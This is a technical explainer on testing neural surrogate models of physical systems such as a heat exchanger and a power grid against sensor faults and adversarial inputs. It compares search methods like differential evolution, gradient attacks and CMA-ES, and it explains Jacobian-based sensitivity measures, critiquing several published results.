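Windmann and colleagues chose the final severities in SensorFault-Bench mainly to make datasets comparable, so they are also not estimates of what happens in plants. Some have a basis in records, such as the gain errors collected in NASA's *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, which shrink a signal to between 30% and 70% of its size. Windmann and colleagues warn that equal severities need not be equal physical faults. In the heat exchanger, a drift of 0.75 SD would be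 about 0.2 meters per second for inlet velocity and 13 kelvin for inlet temperature. A badly calibrated flow meter could produce the velocity error, which is 4%, but a thermometer that is wrong by 13 kelvin is probably broken.

The largest difference is between forecasting models and surrogates that predict fields. A forecasting model has days of history and often dozens of related channels, which can partly make up for one bad sensor. The heat-exchanger surrogate receives a single velocity and no earlier readings. A tester can imitate a frozen sensor or a late reading by combining the velocity from one held-out run with the other inputs from a second run. Faults that distort a sequence over time can be tested only if the surrogate takes a sequence as input.

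Degradation is also a poor measure for a very accurate surrogate. If a flow meter reads 5% too high and the predicted velocities rise by 5%, a surrogate with a clean error of 1.3% has a degradation of about 4. A perfect surrogate would have no clean error, so its degradation would be infinite. For these models, it's better to report the operational error next to the solver's error with the same false reading.

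### Adapting the list to a plant

SensorFault-Bench lets users adjust the end points, the share of affected channels and the distribution of severities, so a plant can replace them with values from its own maintenance records. Calibration reports are the best place to start, because they often give each sensor's error before technicians corrected it. If ten years of reports show flow meters wrong by up to 2% and thermometers by up to 1.5 kelvin, those are better end points for drift than 4% and 13 kelvin. Work orders and stored sensor data can show how often sensors froze or left gaps in the data, and for how long.

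The tester should also record which sensors failed together. Windmann and colleagues cite a case in which low battery voltage affected every temperature sensor on a buoy, so a limit of half the channels would have been too low for that group. Sensors that share a power supply, cable or data converter should fail together in the test.

The best model can depend on how often each fault severity occurs. When Windmann and colleagues gave mild faults more weight, lowering the average severity from one half to one third, PatchTST replaced ModernTCN as the model with the lowest worst-scenario error on the freeways. A plant whose records show mostly small faults should give them more weight, and report the result at full severity separately so that the average doesn't hide it.

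If the records include the sensor readings, the tester can replay real faults. If a second sensor was working at the time, the difference between the two sets of readings shows the error over time, and the tester can add that error to clean inputs. For simpler cases, the Python package *Fault Injector* can add drift, offsets, noise, missing data and stuck readings to a chosen stretch of a recording.

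Maintenance records are incomplete, however. NASA notes that few recorded sensor faults exist, and a plant's log contains only those that somebody noticed. A meter that has read 3% low for years may not appear in it. The tester should therefore add faults that the instruments' manuals or similar plants suggest, and test some severities beyond the largest on record. Running the standard list unchanged also makes sense, since results from a customized list can't be compared with anyone else's.

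## Searching for the worst input using queries alone

To look for faults that nobody thought to put on a fixed list, a tester can use a search program, which submits a batch of inputs and uses the outputs to choose the next batch. Roy and colleagues use differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations and improves it by combining them. They adapted their approach from an attack on image classifiers that changes a single pixel. A "success" in their results is a large change in the surrogate's output, which may not be an error.

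### One generation of differential evolution

Each candidate is k pairs of numbers. The first number in a pair is the index of one of the 102 inputs, and the second is the value that replaces that input. Index 1 is the inlet velocity, index 2 the inlet temperature, and indices 3 to 102 are the heat-flux values. Replacement values are in standard deviations from the training mean, and the study limits them to between −1 and 1. The population has 40 × k candidates, which the program initially spreads evenly over the allowed ranges.

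In every generation, the program creates a rival for each candidate. It takes the best candidate so far and adds a scaled difference between two others, chosen at random:

rival = best + F · (other₁ − other₂)

F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. The program rounds the rival's indices to whole numbers, clips anything outside the limits to the nearest allowed value, and queries the surrogate. It then keeps whichever changes the output more, the rival or the old candidate.

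In an example with k = 1, the candidate (57.2, 0.40) sets input 57, the 55th heat-flux value, to 15.1 kilowatts per square meter and changes the output by 4%. The best candidate so far, (1.3, 0.60), sets the velocity to 4.67 meters per second and changes the output by 17%. The program draws (40, −0.20) and (46, −0.90) as the two others, and F is 0.8. Their difference, (−6, 0.70), scales to (−4.8, 0.56), and adding this to the best candidate gives the rival (−3.5, 1.16). Clipping turns the rival into (1, 1), a velocity of 4.77 meters per second. If the rival changes the output by 21% when queried, it replaces the candidate and becomes the new best, but if the change is only 3%, the candidate stays.

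Once most of the population has clustered around a good solution, its members differ little, so the steps shrink automatically.

Because the program treats an input's index as a quantity, clipping makes the search try the first and last inputs far too often. Suppose the best candidate alters an input in the middle of the list while the other candidates are still spread evenly across it. With F = 0.75, about 6% of new candidates would have an index below 1, and clipping turns all of them into changes to velocity, the first input. Another 6% end up at the last heat-flux value. An even share would be about 1% each. The bias happens to help here because velocity is an influential input. A tester can check for it by repeating the search with the inputs in a different order.

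The search ends after 150 generations, or earlier if the best candidate hasn't improved for 30. The published pseudocode also stops it when the improvement is below 0.01. Roy and colleagues report that most searches took 80 to 120 generations for k up to 5, so their program presumably doesn't apply this rule to every generation, which would end many searches almost at once. A local optimizer can then fine-tune the replacement values in up to 50 steps, without changing which inputs they replace.

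### How many queries the search needs

For k = 1, the tester can try each of the 102 inputs at 21 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, which takes 2,142 queries, or about four seconds. This grid can only miss a failure that fits between two neighboring values, 0.1 standard deviations apart. Differential evolution is more complex, takes up to 6,000 queries, and gives no such guarantee, so there is little reason to use it for single inputs.

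With k = 3, the search makes up to 18,000 queries. A full grid would need about 1.6 billion (171,700 choices of three inputs, with 9,261 combinations of values each) and take 37 days for one clean input, so a tester needs a search.

Coarser grids are still useful. Trying every pair of inputs at five values each takes 128,775 queries, or just over four minutes. Trying every trio at only the lowest and highest allowed values takes 1.4 million queries, or 46 minutes. This second grid finds the worst case if larger changes to an input always have larger effects, which is often roughly true but not guaranteed.

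### What the search found

The table gives the percentage of clean inputs for which Roy and colleagues found a perturbation above each success threshold.

| Threshold | Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | MIMONet | 55.8 | 67.4 | 73.8 | 91.7 |
| 20% | NOMAD | 54.2 | 80.9 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 20% | S-DeepONet | 51.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20% | POD-DeepONet | 71.3 | 73.6 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
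| 30% | MIMONet | 9.4 | 13.1 | 22.6 | 36.1 |
| 30% | NOMAD | 8.6 | 22.6 | 47.7 | 62.3 |
| 30% | S-DeepONet | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | POD-DeepONet | 24.5 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| 40% | MIMONet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | NOMAD | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 17.1 |
| 40% | S-DeepONet | 0 | 77.7 | 93.5 | 99.0 |
| 40% | POD-DeepONet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, the search succeeded on every input for every model and budget, except for NOMAD at k = 1 (87.0%).

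The ranking of the models depends on both the number of altered inputs and the threshold, so a buyer who sees only one column of this table could choose the wrong model. S-DeepONet is by far the worst with three altered inputs and a 30% threshold, but it has the lowest attack success rate of the four with one altered input and a 20% threshold.

These figures are all lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no damaging perturbation exists. In the POD-DeepONet row at 20%, the measured rate falls from 73.6% to 71.9% as k grows from three to five, which seems to show that the search missed some damaging perturbations. The true rate can't fall, because any perturbation of three inputs is also allowed when the budget is five. However, the figures may not all cover the same test inputs. The study states that it tested 310 inputs in each case, but half of its 16 confidence intervals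 at the 30% threshold are as wide as those expected from samples of only about 75 to 220.

The evidence of missed failures is better at k = 10. Those searches typically ran for about 150 generations, the maximum, so many probably stopped because they reached that limit.

Roy and colleagues also repeated the searches with five random seeds. The standard deviation of the success rate was at most 2.8 percentage points, and for POD-DeepONet it was zero from k = 3 upward. They conclude that the vulnerabilities are properties of the models and not accidents of the starting population. That is fair for the failures they found, but five runs of the same method can all miss the same failure, so agreement between seeds is weak evidence about whether a different method would find more.

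The whole set of 4,960 searches took about 180 hours on graphics processors and at most about 141 million queries.

### Was random search a fair comparison?

To show that the search exploits real structure in the models, Roy and colleagues compared it with random perturbations under the same limits. At the 30% threshold, the random perturbations succeeded on at most 8.7% of inputs for any model and budget. But Roy and colleagues tried only 50 random perturbations per input, compared with thousands of tries for differential evolution.

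This matters most at k = 1, where nearly all the successful perturbations alter velocity or temperature. A random draw picks one of these two inputs with probability 2/102, so 50 draws miss both 37% of the time. With 6,000 draws, about 59 would alter the velocity, and the highest velocity among them would on average be within 0.04 standard deviations of the upper limit. Random search with the same number of queries would probably have come close to differential evolution at k = 1.

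At k = 3, the search's advantage is more convincing. If S-DeepONet failed only when the last three heat-flux values changed together, 18,000 random draws would have about a 10% chance of including that trio. Changing other trios can also make it fail, so random search would succeed somewhat more often, but it is unlikely to reach 94.5%.

A random baseline can also find more failures without extra queries. In *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, Downing and Bultan sample only at the edge of the allowed region, since inputs further from the clean one are more likely to fail. If a sampled value is impossible, such as a pixel brighter than white, they clip it to the limit instead of discarding the sample. In their tests on image classifiers, clipping found more failures, and more kinds of failure, than discarding. For the heat exchanger, the equivalent is to set each altered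 input to −1 or 1.

### Bad gradients or a weak gradient attack?

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack for testers who can see inside a model. At each step, it computes the gradient of the output change with respect to the inputs, moves the inputs slightly in the direction that increases the change, and resets any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. Roy and colleagues ran it for 100 steps of size 0.01 from random starting points. The table compares success rates at the 30% threshold. All the rates are multiples of 2%, so they probably come from 50 inputs, which would explain why the differential evolution figures differ from those above.

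| Model | Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | PGD | 0 | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| MIMONet | Evolution | 12 | 16 | 30 | 36 |
| NOMAD | PGD | 16 | 30 | 44 | 82 |
| NOMAD | Evolution | 12 | 22 | 50 | 66 |
| S-DeepONet | PGD | 8 | 6 | 22 | 44 |
| S-DeepONet | Evolution | 26 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| POD-DeepONet | PGD | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| POD-DeepONet | Evolution | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |

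Roy and colleagues say PGD failed on POD-DeepONet because the model selects from a discrete set of shapes, which makes its gradients nearly flat and piecewise constant. This explanation is doubtful. The model always uses the same 32 shapes per field and predicts only their weights, and PGD did well on NOMAD, whose layers also make its gradients piecewise constant. POD-DeepONet should be an easy target because it responds to almost nothing except one input, so a gradient-based attack only has to push that input to its limit.

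The results suggest that PGD was a weak attack here. It changed POD-DeepONet's output by 2% to 6% on average, while the random perturbations changed it more at every budget (5% to 18%). PGD's success rate also fell from 6% to 0% when the budget rose from one input to three, even though the larger budget still allowed every single-input perturbation.

The step size may be part of the problem. If each step moves a value by a fixed 0.01, then 100 steps move it by at most 1, half the allowed range. If the steps are proportional to the gradient, a model with small gradients hardly moves the value. The paper also mentions that gradients can vanish "with dropout active during attack". Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and testers should turn it off during attacks. The case is less clear for S-DeepONet. Its recurrent branch passes information through 100 steps, which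 could make gradients hard to use, but PGD did at least do better than random perturbations on this model.

The NOMAD results are more useful to a tester. At k = 10, PGD succeeded on 41 of the 50 inputs and differential evolution on 33. If both attacks had the same limits, at least eight inputs had a damaging perturbation that differential evolution failed to find. Even at k = 1, differential evolution missed at least two damaging perturbations, which the grid of 2,142 queries would very probably have found.

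### Estimating gradients from queries

A tester with black-box access can also use gradients by estimating them from queries. The simplest way is to change the inputs slightly, one at a time, as with the toy surrogate earlier. Each gradient takes 103 queries for the heat exchanger, so an attack of 100 steps takes 10,300. Five such attacks from different starting points would take fewer queries than one differential evolution search at k = 10. A buyer who can't see the weights can therefore use the method that did best on NOMAD, and a test of a smooth model should include it.

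Changing one input at a time takes more queries as the number of inputs grows, which is a problem for surrogates that take a whole field as input. A second method changes all the inputs at once in random directions and averages the results, giving more weight to directions that increase the error. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, cite earlier work on images in which this method took 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than changing one pixel at a time. Both methods need precise outputs. If a device rounds its predictions, a small change to the input may not change the output, in which case the tester has to use larger steps or another search method.

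### Other searches, and when each one fits

Random local search is the simplest alternative. It makes a random change to the current best perturbation and keeps the change if the error grows. Square Attack, a well-known version for images, changes square patches of neighboring pixels. A tester could similarly change neighboring points of a field or stretches of a heat-flux profile, which suits faults that affect a group of sensors. Random local search needs no gradients, but it can get stuck when every small change reduces the error.

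CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) samples candidates from a normal distribution. After each generation, it moves the center of the distribution toward the best candidates and stretches the distribution in the directions that led to them. The search can therefore exploit combinations of inputs, such as two that do more damage when they rise together. CMA-ES suits problems with roughly ten to a hundred continuous inputs. Roy and colleagues chose differential evolution instead because their search must also decide which inputs to change. That reason doesn't apply when the threat model already specifies which inputs can change, for example velocity, temperature and three coefficients of a smooth profile.

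Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses it to choose the next query. The extra computing makes sense when each result takes a long time to obtain. For the heat exchanger, Bayesian optimization would suit a search for the surrogate's largest error over velocity, temperature and peak heat flux, because each result needs a Fluent run. With three inputs, 100 runs could cover the space reasonably well.

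The choice of search method also depends on the goal of the search. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports that its method did poorly on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, when the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, and notes that earlier work found a similar pattern with other optimizers. A plant owner may have a similarly narrow goal, such as finding inputs where the surrogate underestimates pressure. The tester should then compare search methods on that goal.

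### Comparisons with equal budgets

The best recent comparison of these methods comes from computer vision. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) trained 100 networks on scenes drawn by a program with 13 to 69 adjustable parameters, such as the position of a lamp or the pose of a person. Two of the four tasks, estimating the angle of a surface and the positions of a person's joints, are regression tasks, like a surrogate's. The program provides the correct answer for every scene it draws, so the searches could maximize the true error. Searching this way with Fluent would be far too slow.

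Six search methods each had a million queries per network. Nugent and Deng then tested every network on the worst scenes found for the other networks. The table shows which method found the worst scene for each network.

| Task (parameters) | CMA-ES | Differential evolution | Bayesian optimization | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface angles (25) | 17 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Finding a chair, simple room (13) | 4 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
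| Finding a chair, full room (69) | 24 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Body pose (49) | 0 | 7 | 11 | 7 |

The other two methods, random sampling and systematically dividing the space into boxes, found none. For surface angles, the worst error of ordinarily trained networks across a million random scenes was 8 degrees, while CMA-ES found an error of 43 degrees. This result is much stronger evidence against random search than the comparison with 50 tries.

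CMA-ES found the worst case most often overall, but never for body pose. Differential evolution failed badly on the task with 69 parameters. The largest error it found in ordinarily trained networks was 0.05, compared with 0.03 for random sampling and 1.91 for CMA-ES. A tester who used only differential evolution would have concluded that these networks had almost no serious failures. The search could adjust all 69 parameters at once, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a search that changes three inputs out of 102, but it is a good reason to run a second method.

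Nugent and Deng trained some networks on difficult scenes that a small version of CMA-ES found during training. For these networks, in the simple room, the full CMA-ES search found a worst error of only 0.07, compared with 0.38 for random sampling and 1.71 for Bayesian optimization. Training against one search method may have made the remaining failures harder for that method to find. Buyers should ask which search method the vendor used in training and test with a different one.

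The way a tester describes the inputs also affects how well a search works. In an early version of the program, moving an object slightly also changed its color in a seemingly random way. In the simple room, direct searches of the specially trained networks found an average worst error of 1.13, but testing them on scenes found for other networks raised it to 3.11. After Nugent and Deng removed the jumps in color, the two errors were much closer, at 1.77 and 2.16. The index in the heat-exchanger search has a similar flaw, because going from index 2 to index 3 switches from temperature to heat flux.

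Zarzecki and Arabas also find that no method is always best. They compared seven methods, four of them forms of differential evolution, on image classifiers. On small images, with the largest perturbations they allowed, plain differential evolution had the highest success rate (60%) when the search ignored the size of the perturbation. Adding a light penalty on size raised the success rate of an ordinary evolutionary algorithm from 57% to 97%, but that of plain differential evolution only to 74%. In the runs without the penalty, every success came at the first recorded step, so the random starting population may explain most of the successes. They also ran a simple local search many times from different seeds and found that it ended at different perturbations, so one run is not enough.

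### A search on a power-grid surrogate

Some physics problems have a solver fast enough to include in the search. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) tested a network that predicts AC power flow, the voltages and power flows produced by a given pattern of generation and demand. The test grid had 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. Parker searched for inputs on which the network's predictions deviate most from the power-flow equations, and found voltage errors of up to 8% of the nominal voltage.

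A second search looked for the smallest change to a training case that would make the network predict a voltage of at least 0.94, the lower limit, when the true voltage was 0.90 or less. This error is dangerous because an operator who trusted the network would see nothing wrong. The search found such a case in 64 of 90 attempts, and most of these cases needed changes to only one or two inputs. In one, changing the voltage setting at a single bus by 0.04 was enough.

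The 26 failed attempts don't show those cases are safe, because the optimizer only searches locally and did not converge. Parker also kept the demand fixed and expects worse cases to exist.

This was a white-box test, since the optimizer used the network's gradients. But on a grid this small, a black-box tester could get similar results. With demand fixed, there are only about eight inputs to adjust. Trying every combination of 21 values for each pair of inputs takes 12,348 queries and as many power-flow solutions, which an ordinary computer can calculate quickly. On a national grid with thousands of buses, the tester would need one of the searches above.

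### Testing through substitute models

Sometimes a tester can make only a few queries, because a vendor charges for them or the device responds slowly. The tester can then train a substitute model, attack it with gradients and try the resulting perturbations on the real surrogate, using one query for each. The training data can come from the solver, plant records or earlier queries. A tester with even a few minutes of unrestricted access to the heat-exchanger surrogate could make 100,000 queries in 200 seconds and collect about 80 times as many training examples as its developers had. These examples should include altered profiles, because a substitute trained only on half sine waves would not reliably learn how the surrogate responds to a single wrong heat-flux value.

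A perturbation that breaks the substitute may not affect the real surrogate, and transfer between the four heat-exchanger models was often poor. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose using several substitutes, including at least one that closely resembles the target and one that doesn't. They measure similarity by comparing how the networks' internal layers respond to the same inputs. The proposal is sensible, but it concerns image classifiers, and they report no experiments. It also suits developers better than buyers, because a buyer with only black-box access can't see the internal layers. A buyer could instead compare how the models' outputs change under the same perturbations.

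Substitutes are useful even when queries are plentiful. In the full room, Nugent and Deng's direct searches found an average worst error of 0.55 for their specially trained networks. Testing those networks on scenes found for other networks raised this to 0.87 and took very few queries compared with the millions used in the direct searches.

### A search plan for the heat exchanger

A tester can begin with checks that depend little on chance and then run searches. The table gives a plan for a budget of three altered inputs.

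| Stage | Queries per clean input | Time at 2 ms per query |
|---|---|---|
| Every input at 21 values | 2,142 | 4 s |
| Every pair of inputs at both ends of the range | 20,604 | 41 s |
| Every trio of the 20 inputs with the largest effects, at both ends | 9,120 | 18 s |
| Differential evolution | 18,000 | 36 s |
| Gradient attack with estimated gradients, or CMA-ES | 18,000 | 36 s |
| Random search at the ends of the range | 18,000 | 36 s |

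For all 310 held-out inputs, this takes about 15 hours. The tester can also use the single-input grid to check the searches, by running each one with k = 1 and comparing its maximum with the grid's. If a search finds a clearly smaller maximum, its settings need work before anyone relies on it at k = 3.

The two main searches should use different methods and the same number of queries, including those for estimating gradients. Both should include the worst perturbations from the grids among their starting candidates, so that a larger budget can never give a lower success rate than a smaller one. The tester should then apply each perturbation the searches find to all the other clean inputs. This may reveal failures that the individual searches missed and, with one perturbation per input, takes 96,100 queries, or just over three minutes.

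The tester then doubles the number of queries, perhaps on a random sample of 50 inputs, and keeps doubling until neither the success rate nor the largest error changes noticeably. Nugent and Deng applied a similar check to their comparison of training methods, where the ratio between the best two changed by less than 1% over the last quarter of the queries. They also prove that no finite number of queries can rule out a sudden jump, since a network may fail only in a small region that the search hasn't reached. It is reasonable to stop after two doublings without a noticeable change. If one search keeps finding worse inputs than the other, the tester should give the better one more queries and restart the weaker one from the better one's results.

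## Measuring which inputs the surrogate depends on

A sensitivity measurement covers every input, including those that a search for the worst perturbations didn't change. It shows which instruments most need protection and whether any inputs have no effect on the surrogate's output.

### The effect of one input on the whole field

The Jacobian is a table of rates, with a row for every output number and a column for every input. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one input. With 15,908 outputs and 102 inputs, the heat-exchanger surrogates have Jacobians of about 1.6 million entries, and the entries differ from one clean input to the next. Roy and colleagues reduce each column to a single number, its column norm:

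sᵢ = √(sum of the squared entries in column i)

If a tiny increase h in one input changes one output by 3h, another by 4h and the rest not at all, the column norm of that input is 5.

Roy and colleagues calculated the norms from gradients. A black-box tester can estimate them with 103 queries, as for a gradient, by raising one input at a time by a small step h and measuring how far the whole field moves:

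sᵢ ≈ ‖F(x with input i raised by h) − F(x)‖₂ / h

The same queries also give the sensitivity of any part of the output, such as the pressure alone.

The step must be neither too large nor too small. Suppose the output is x² and the tester wants the slope at x = 1, which is 2. A step of 0.1 gives (1.21 − 1)/0.1 = 2.1, because the curve bends. A central difference, which steps in both directions, gives (1.21 − 0.81)/0.2 = 2.0 but needs 204 queries for 102 inputs. If the step is very small, the two outputs are nearly equal and their difference is mostly rounding error.

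Mikulski and Uhl (2026), in *Derivative Computation in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, show that the best step for a central difference is proportional to the cube root of the relative rounding error. That cube root is about 0.005 for single-precision numbers and about 0.1 for a device that rounds outputs near 1 to three decimals. The right multiple of the cube root depends on the network, so they try a range of steps and keep the one whose estimate best matches the exact derivative. A black-box tester doesn't have the exact derivative, but can try several steps and use one from a range where the estimate hardly changes.

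The inputs also need a common unit, since a change of 1 meter per second isn't comparable to a change of 1 watt per square meter. Roy and colleagues measure every input in standard deviations. For a stress test, it's better to multiply each column norm by the largest change the threat model allows for that input. In the heat-exchanger study, the search could change a heat-flux value at the end of the channel by up to three standard deviations, but an inlet velocity near its mean by only about one. With equal column norms, the end value could therefore change the output about three times as much, which may partly explain why S-DeepONet's successful perturbations cluster at one end of the profile.

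An input may matter at low flow but not at high flow, so testing around one clean input is not enough. The usual remedy is the Morris method, which repeats the one-at-a-time changes from many starting points, often with fairly large steps. *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026) calls each resulting slope an elementary effect. If the average of an input's elementary effects is large, the input matters. A large spread means that the input's effect depends on the starting point, either because the response is curved or because other inputs alter the effect. The method can't distinguish between these two causes.

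*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) applies the Morris method to a model of material strength with ten inputs. The method identified the same three inputs with 44 runs as another analysis did with two million. For the heat exchanger, repeating the measurement at all 310 held-out inputs takes 31,930 queries and just over a minute.

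### The effective perturbation dimension

Roy and colleagues summarize the column norms in one number, the effective perturbation dimension:

d_eff = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_d²)

where d is the number of inputs. If only one input has any effect, d_eff is 1. If all 102 have equal effects, it is 102. For three inputs with norms 6, 3 and 2, the sum is 11 and the sum of squares is 49, so d_eff is 121/49, or about 2.5.

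The same formula is known elsewhere as the participation ratio. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) applies it to eigenvalues and describes it as a softer version of counting the nonzero ones.

A low d_eff guarantees that at least one input is influential. Define the total sensitivity ‖s‖ as the square root of the sum of squares, which is 7 in the example, and let s₁ be the largest norm. Then

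s₁ / ‖s‖ ≥ 1 / √d_eff

The bound holds because no norm exceeds s₁. Multiplying the sum of the norms by s₁ therefore gives at least the sum of their squares, which is ‖s‖². Dividing both sides by ‖s‖ and by the sum of the norms gives s₁/‖s‖ ≥ ‖s‖/(sum of the norms) = 1/√d_eff. In the example, the bound is 7/11, or 0.64, and the true share is 6/7, or 0.86.

A high d_eff doesn't rule out a dominant input. Suppose one input has a norm of 19 and the other 101 have norms of 1. Then d_eff is 120²/462, or about 31, although the first input alone has 88% of the total sensitivity. d_eff is high because the many weak inputs raise the sum of the norms much more than the sum of their squares.

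The value of d_eff also depends on how the developers chose the inputs. If they described the heat-flux profile by its peak instead of by 100 separate values, the surrogate would have three inputs and d_eff could not exceed 3. Comparisons therefore make sense only between surrogates with the same inputs in the same units.

### Concentration and magnitude in the four surrogates

Roy and colleagues measured d_eff on 50 held-out inputs. The averages were 1.02 for POD-DeepONet, 4.35 for S-DeepONet, 31.3 for NOMAD and 31.9 for MIMONet. Concentration alone does not decide vulnerability, because at a sparsity budget of three altered inputs S-DeepONet did far worse than POD-DeepONet, even though its d_eff was higher.

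They explain this by how concentrated a model's sensitivity is in a few inputs and how large that sensitivity is. In their account, POD-DeepONet's sensitivity is extremely concentrated, but its mean column norm is low, and building its output from 32 fixed shapes per field limits the error. S-DeepONet's sensitivity is fairly concentrated and large enough for an attack to do harm. MIMONet and NOMAD have high sensitivity, but it is spread over so many inputs that an attacker has to change several at once.

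The underlying formula assumes that the surrogate responds linearly and that the columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular. If an attacker may change k inputs by up to r each, the largest relative output change is

(r · ‖s‖ / ‖F(x)‖) × √(s₁² + … + s_k²) / ‖s‖

with the norms sorted from largest to smallest. The first factor is the magnitude and the second the concentration.

The magnitude in this formula is the total sensitivity, not the mean column norm, and the two can differ widely. Spreading a fixed total over more inputs raises the mean. For example, norms of 7, 0 and 0 have the same total as three norms of 4.04, but the mean is 2.3 in the first case and 4.04 in the second. However, the study's appendix lists the four mean norms in a column labeled as the total.

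The correct totals can be calculated from the published figures by multiplying the mean norm by 102, which gives the sum of the norms, and dividing by √d_eff. Dividing by √d_eff again gives the smallest possible value of the largest single norm. The study includes neither of these recalculated quantities.

| Model | d_eff | Mean norm (published) | Total (recalculated) | Largest norm is at least (recalculated) | Success at k = 1, 30% threshold |
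|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 24.5% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 0.039 | 0.019 | 17.1% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 0.040 | 0.0072 | 8.6% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 0.042 | 0.0074 | 9.4% |

The largest mean norm is almost eight times the smallest, but the largest total is only 1.4 times the smallest. POD-DeepONet's low magnitude therefore results mostly from its concentration, and the second factor explains little of the difference between these four models.

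When only one input is altered, the total cancels out of the formula, leaving only the largest norm. The models rank in the same order by the lower bounds on that norm as by success rate, although the gap between NOMAD and MIMONet is too small to be meaningful. This suggests that concentration has the expected effect at k = 1, where POD-DeepONet was the most vulnerable of the four models.

The agreement is only suggestive. The published figures are also consistent with a largest norm of about 0.035 for NOMAD and 0.037 for MIMONet, five times the lower bounds and higher than POD-DeepONet's. Both models quite likely have a dominant input, because every successful single-input perturbation changed the velocity or the temperature. S-DeepONet also drops from second place to last at a 20% threshold. A tester who has measured the norms doesn't need the bound and should report the largest norm instead.

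The individual norms were more informative than d_eff. S-DeepONet's norms are highest for the inlet velocity and the last three heat-flux values, and the search chose among heat-flux values almost in proportion to their norms (correlation 0.99). For this model, a tester could have found the weak spot with 103 queries per clean input. The correlation was weaker for MIMONet (0.50) and NOMAD (0.57).

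### Does the low-rank output cap the error?

Building the output from fixed shapes limits the form an error can take but not its size. For example, if a surrogate can only return multiples of one shape, doubling the weight still doubles the whole field. The study's bound for this model depends on the sensitivity of the weights and the number of altered inputs, but not on the number of shapes.

POD-DeepONet's d_eff of 1.02 offers a simpler explanation for why its success rate barely rises with the sparsity budget. This value means that the norms of the other 101 inputs add up to only about 1% of the largest norm. Once the search has pushed the one influential input to its limit, changing nine more achieves almost nothing. Another surrogate with a low-rank output might respond strongly to many inputs, so a buyer shouldn't assume it would have the same ceiling.

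The theory should also predict how large the errors will be, but the appendix gives only the labels "Low (capped)", "High" and "Moderate" instead of numbers. According to the appendix, the predicted ranking holds, with POD-DeepONet the least vulnerable. POD-DeepONet does have the lowest mean error, but the same table shows a higher attack success rate for it than for MIMONet or NOMAD.

The published norms give implausible numbers here. POD-DeepONet's largest norm is 0.03 and the search can change an input by about three standard deviations, so the field should move by at most 0.09. For that to be a 30% change, the size of the whole field would have to be 0.3. Spread over 15,908 outputs, a total of 0.3 gives a typical value of 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is far too small for a real flow field. The published norms have probably been divided by some factor, perhaps the square root of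 the number of outputs. A common factor would not affect comparisons between the models, but the norms can't be used to predict an error until the factor is known.

### What the diagnostic misses

Column norms measure how a surrogate responds to small changes, and it may respond quite differently to large ones. A network can be flat around the clean input and rise steeply further away, so the norm can be zero even though larger changes are dangerous. Roy and colleagues report that the linear approximation was accurate to within 8% for changes of one standard deviation, but their search could make changes three times as large. When queries are fast, the single-input grid is a better test of single faults because it measures the effects of large changes directly. Column norms are more useful when queries are slow or expensive.

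Column norms also don't measure the combined effect of inputs. If the output is x₁ · x₂ and both inputs are zero, both column norms are zero, but raising both inputs to 1 changes the output by 1. Even in a linear model, the norms leave out direction. Two inputs with column norms of 1 give a d_eff of 2 whether their columns point the same way or in opposite directions, but raising both inputs by 1 changes the output by 2 in the first case and by nothing in the second.

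Roy and colleagues assume the columns are perpendicular because the average cosine between pairs was below 0.05. But 102 inputs form 5,151 pairs, so the average can be low even if the columns for the few inputs that matter most are not close to perpendicular. Neighboring heat-flux values may well have similar effects. A tester who has saved the 103 outputs can check the angles between the largest columns without new queries.

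Singular values account for these angles because they measure the response to combinations of inputs. In the follow-up *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Roy and colleagues describe d_eff as a measure of how fast the singular values decay, which differs from the original study's definition. For two inputs with identical columns, the formula gives 2 when applied to column norms and 1 when applied to singular values. Anyone who reports d_eff should state which version they used.

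Sobol' indices are more informative when several inputs change by large amounts at once. They divide the variance of an output into shares due to single inputs and to combinations of inputs. In Francom and Nachtsheim's example, one input explained about 70% of the variance alone and another 6% in combination with a second input. Computing the indices can require a very large number of runs, but a fast surrogate can process two million queries in just over an hour. Sobol' indices also assume that the inputs vary independently, which is not true of heat-flux values in normal operation. Shapley values allow for dependent inputs and divide the effect of each combination among the inputs in it.

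None of these measures shows whether the surrogate's sensitivities are physically correct, meaning that they match the solver's. A surrogate can make acceptable predictions even when its sensitivities are wrong. *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (Behroozi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a central failure of operators trained only on solutions.

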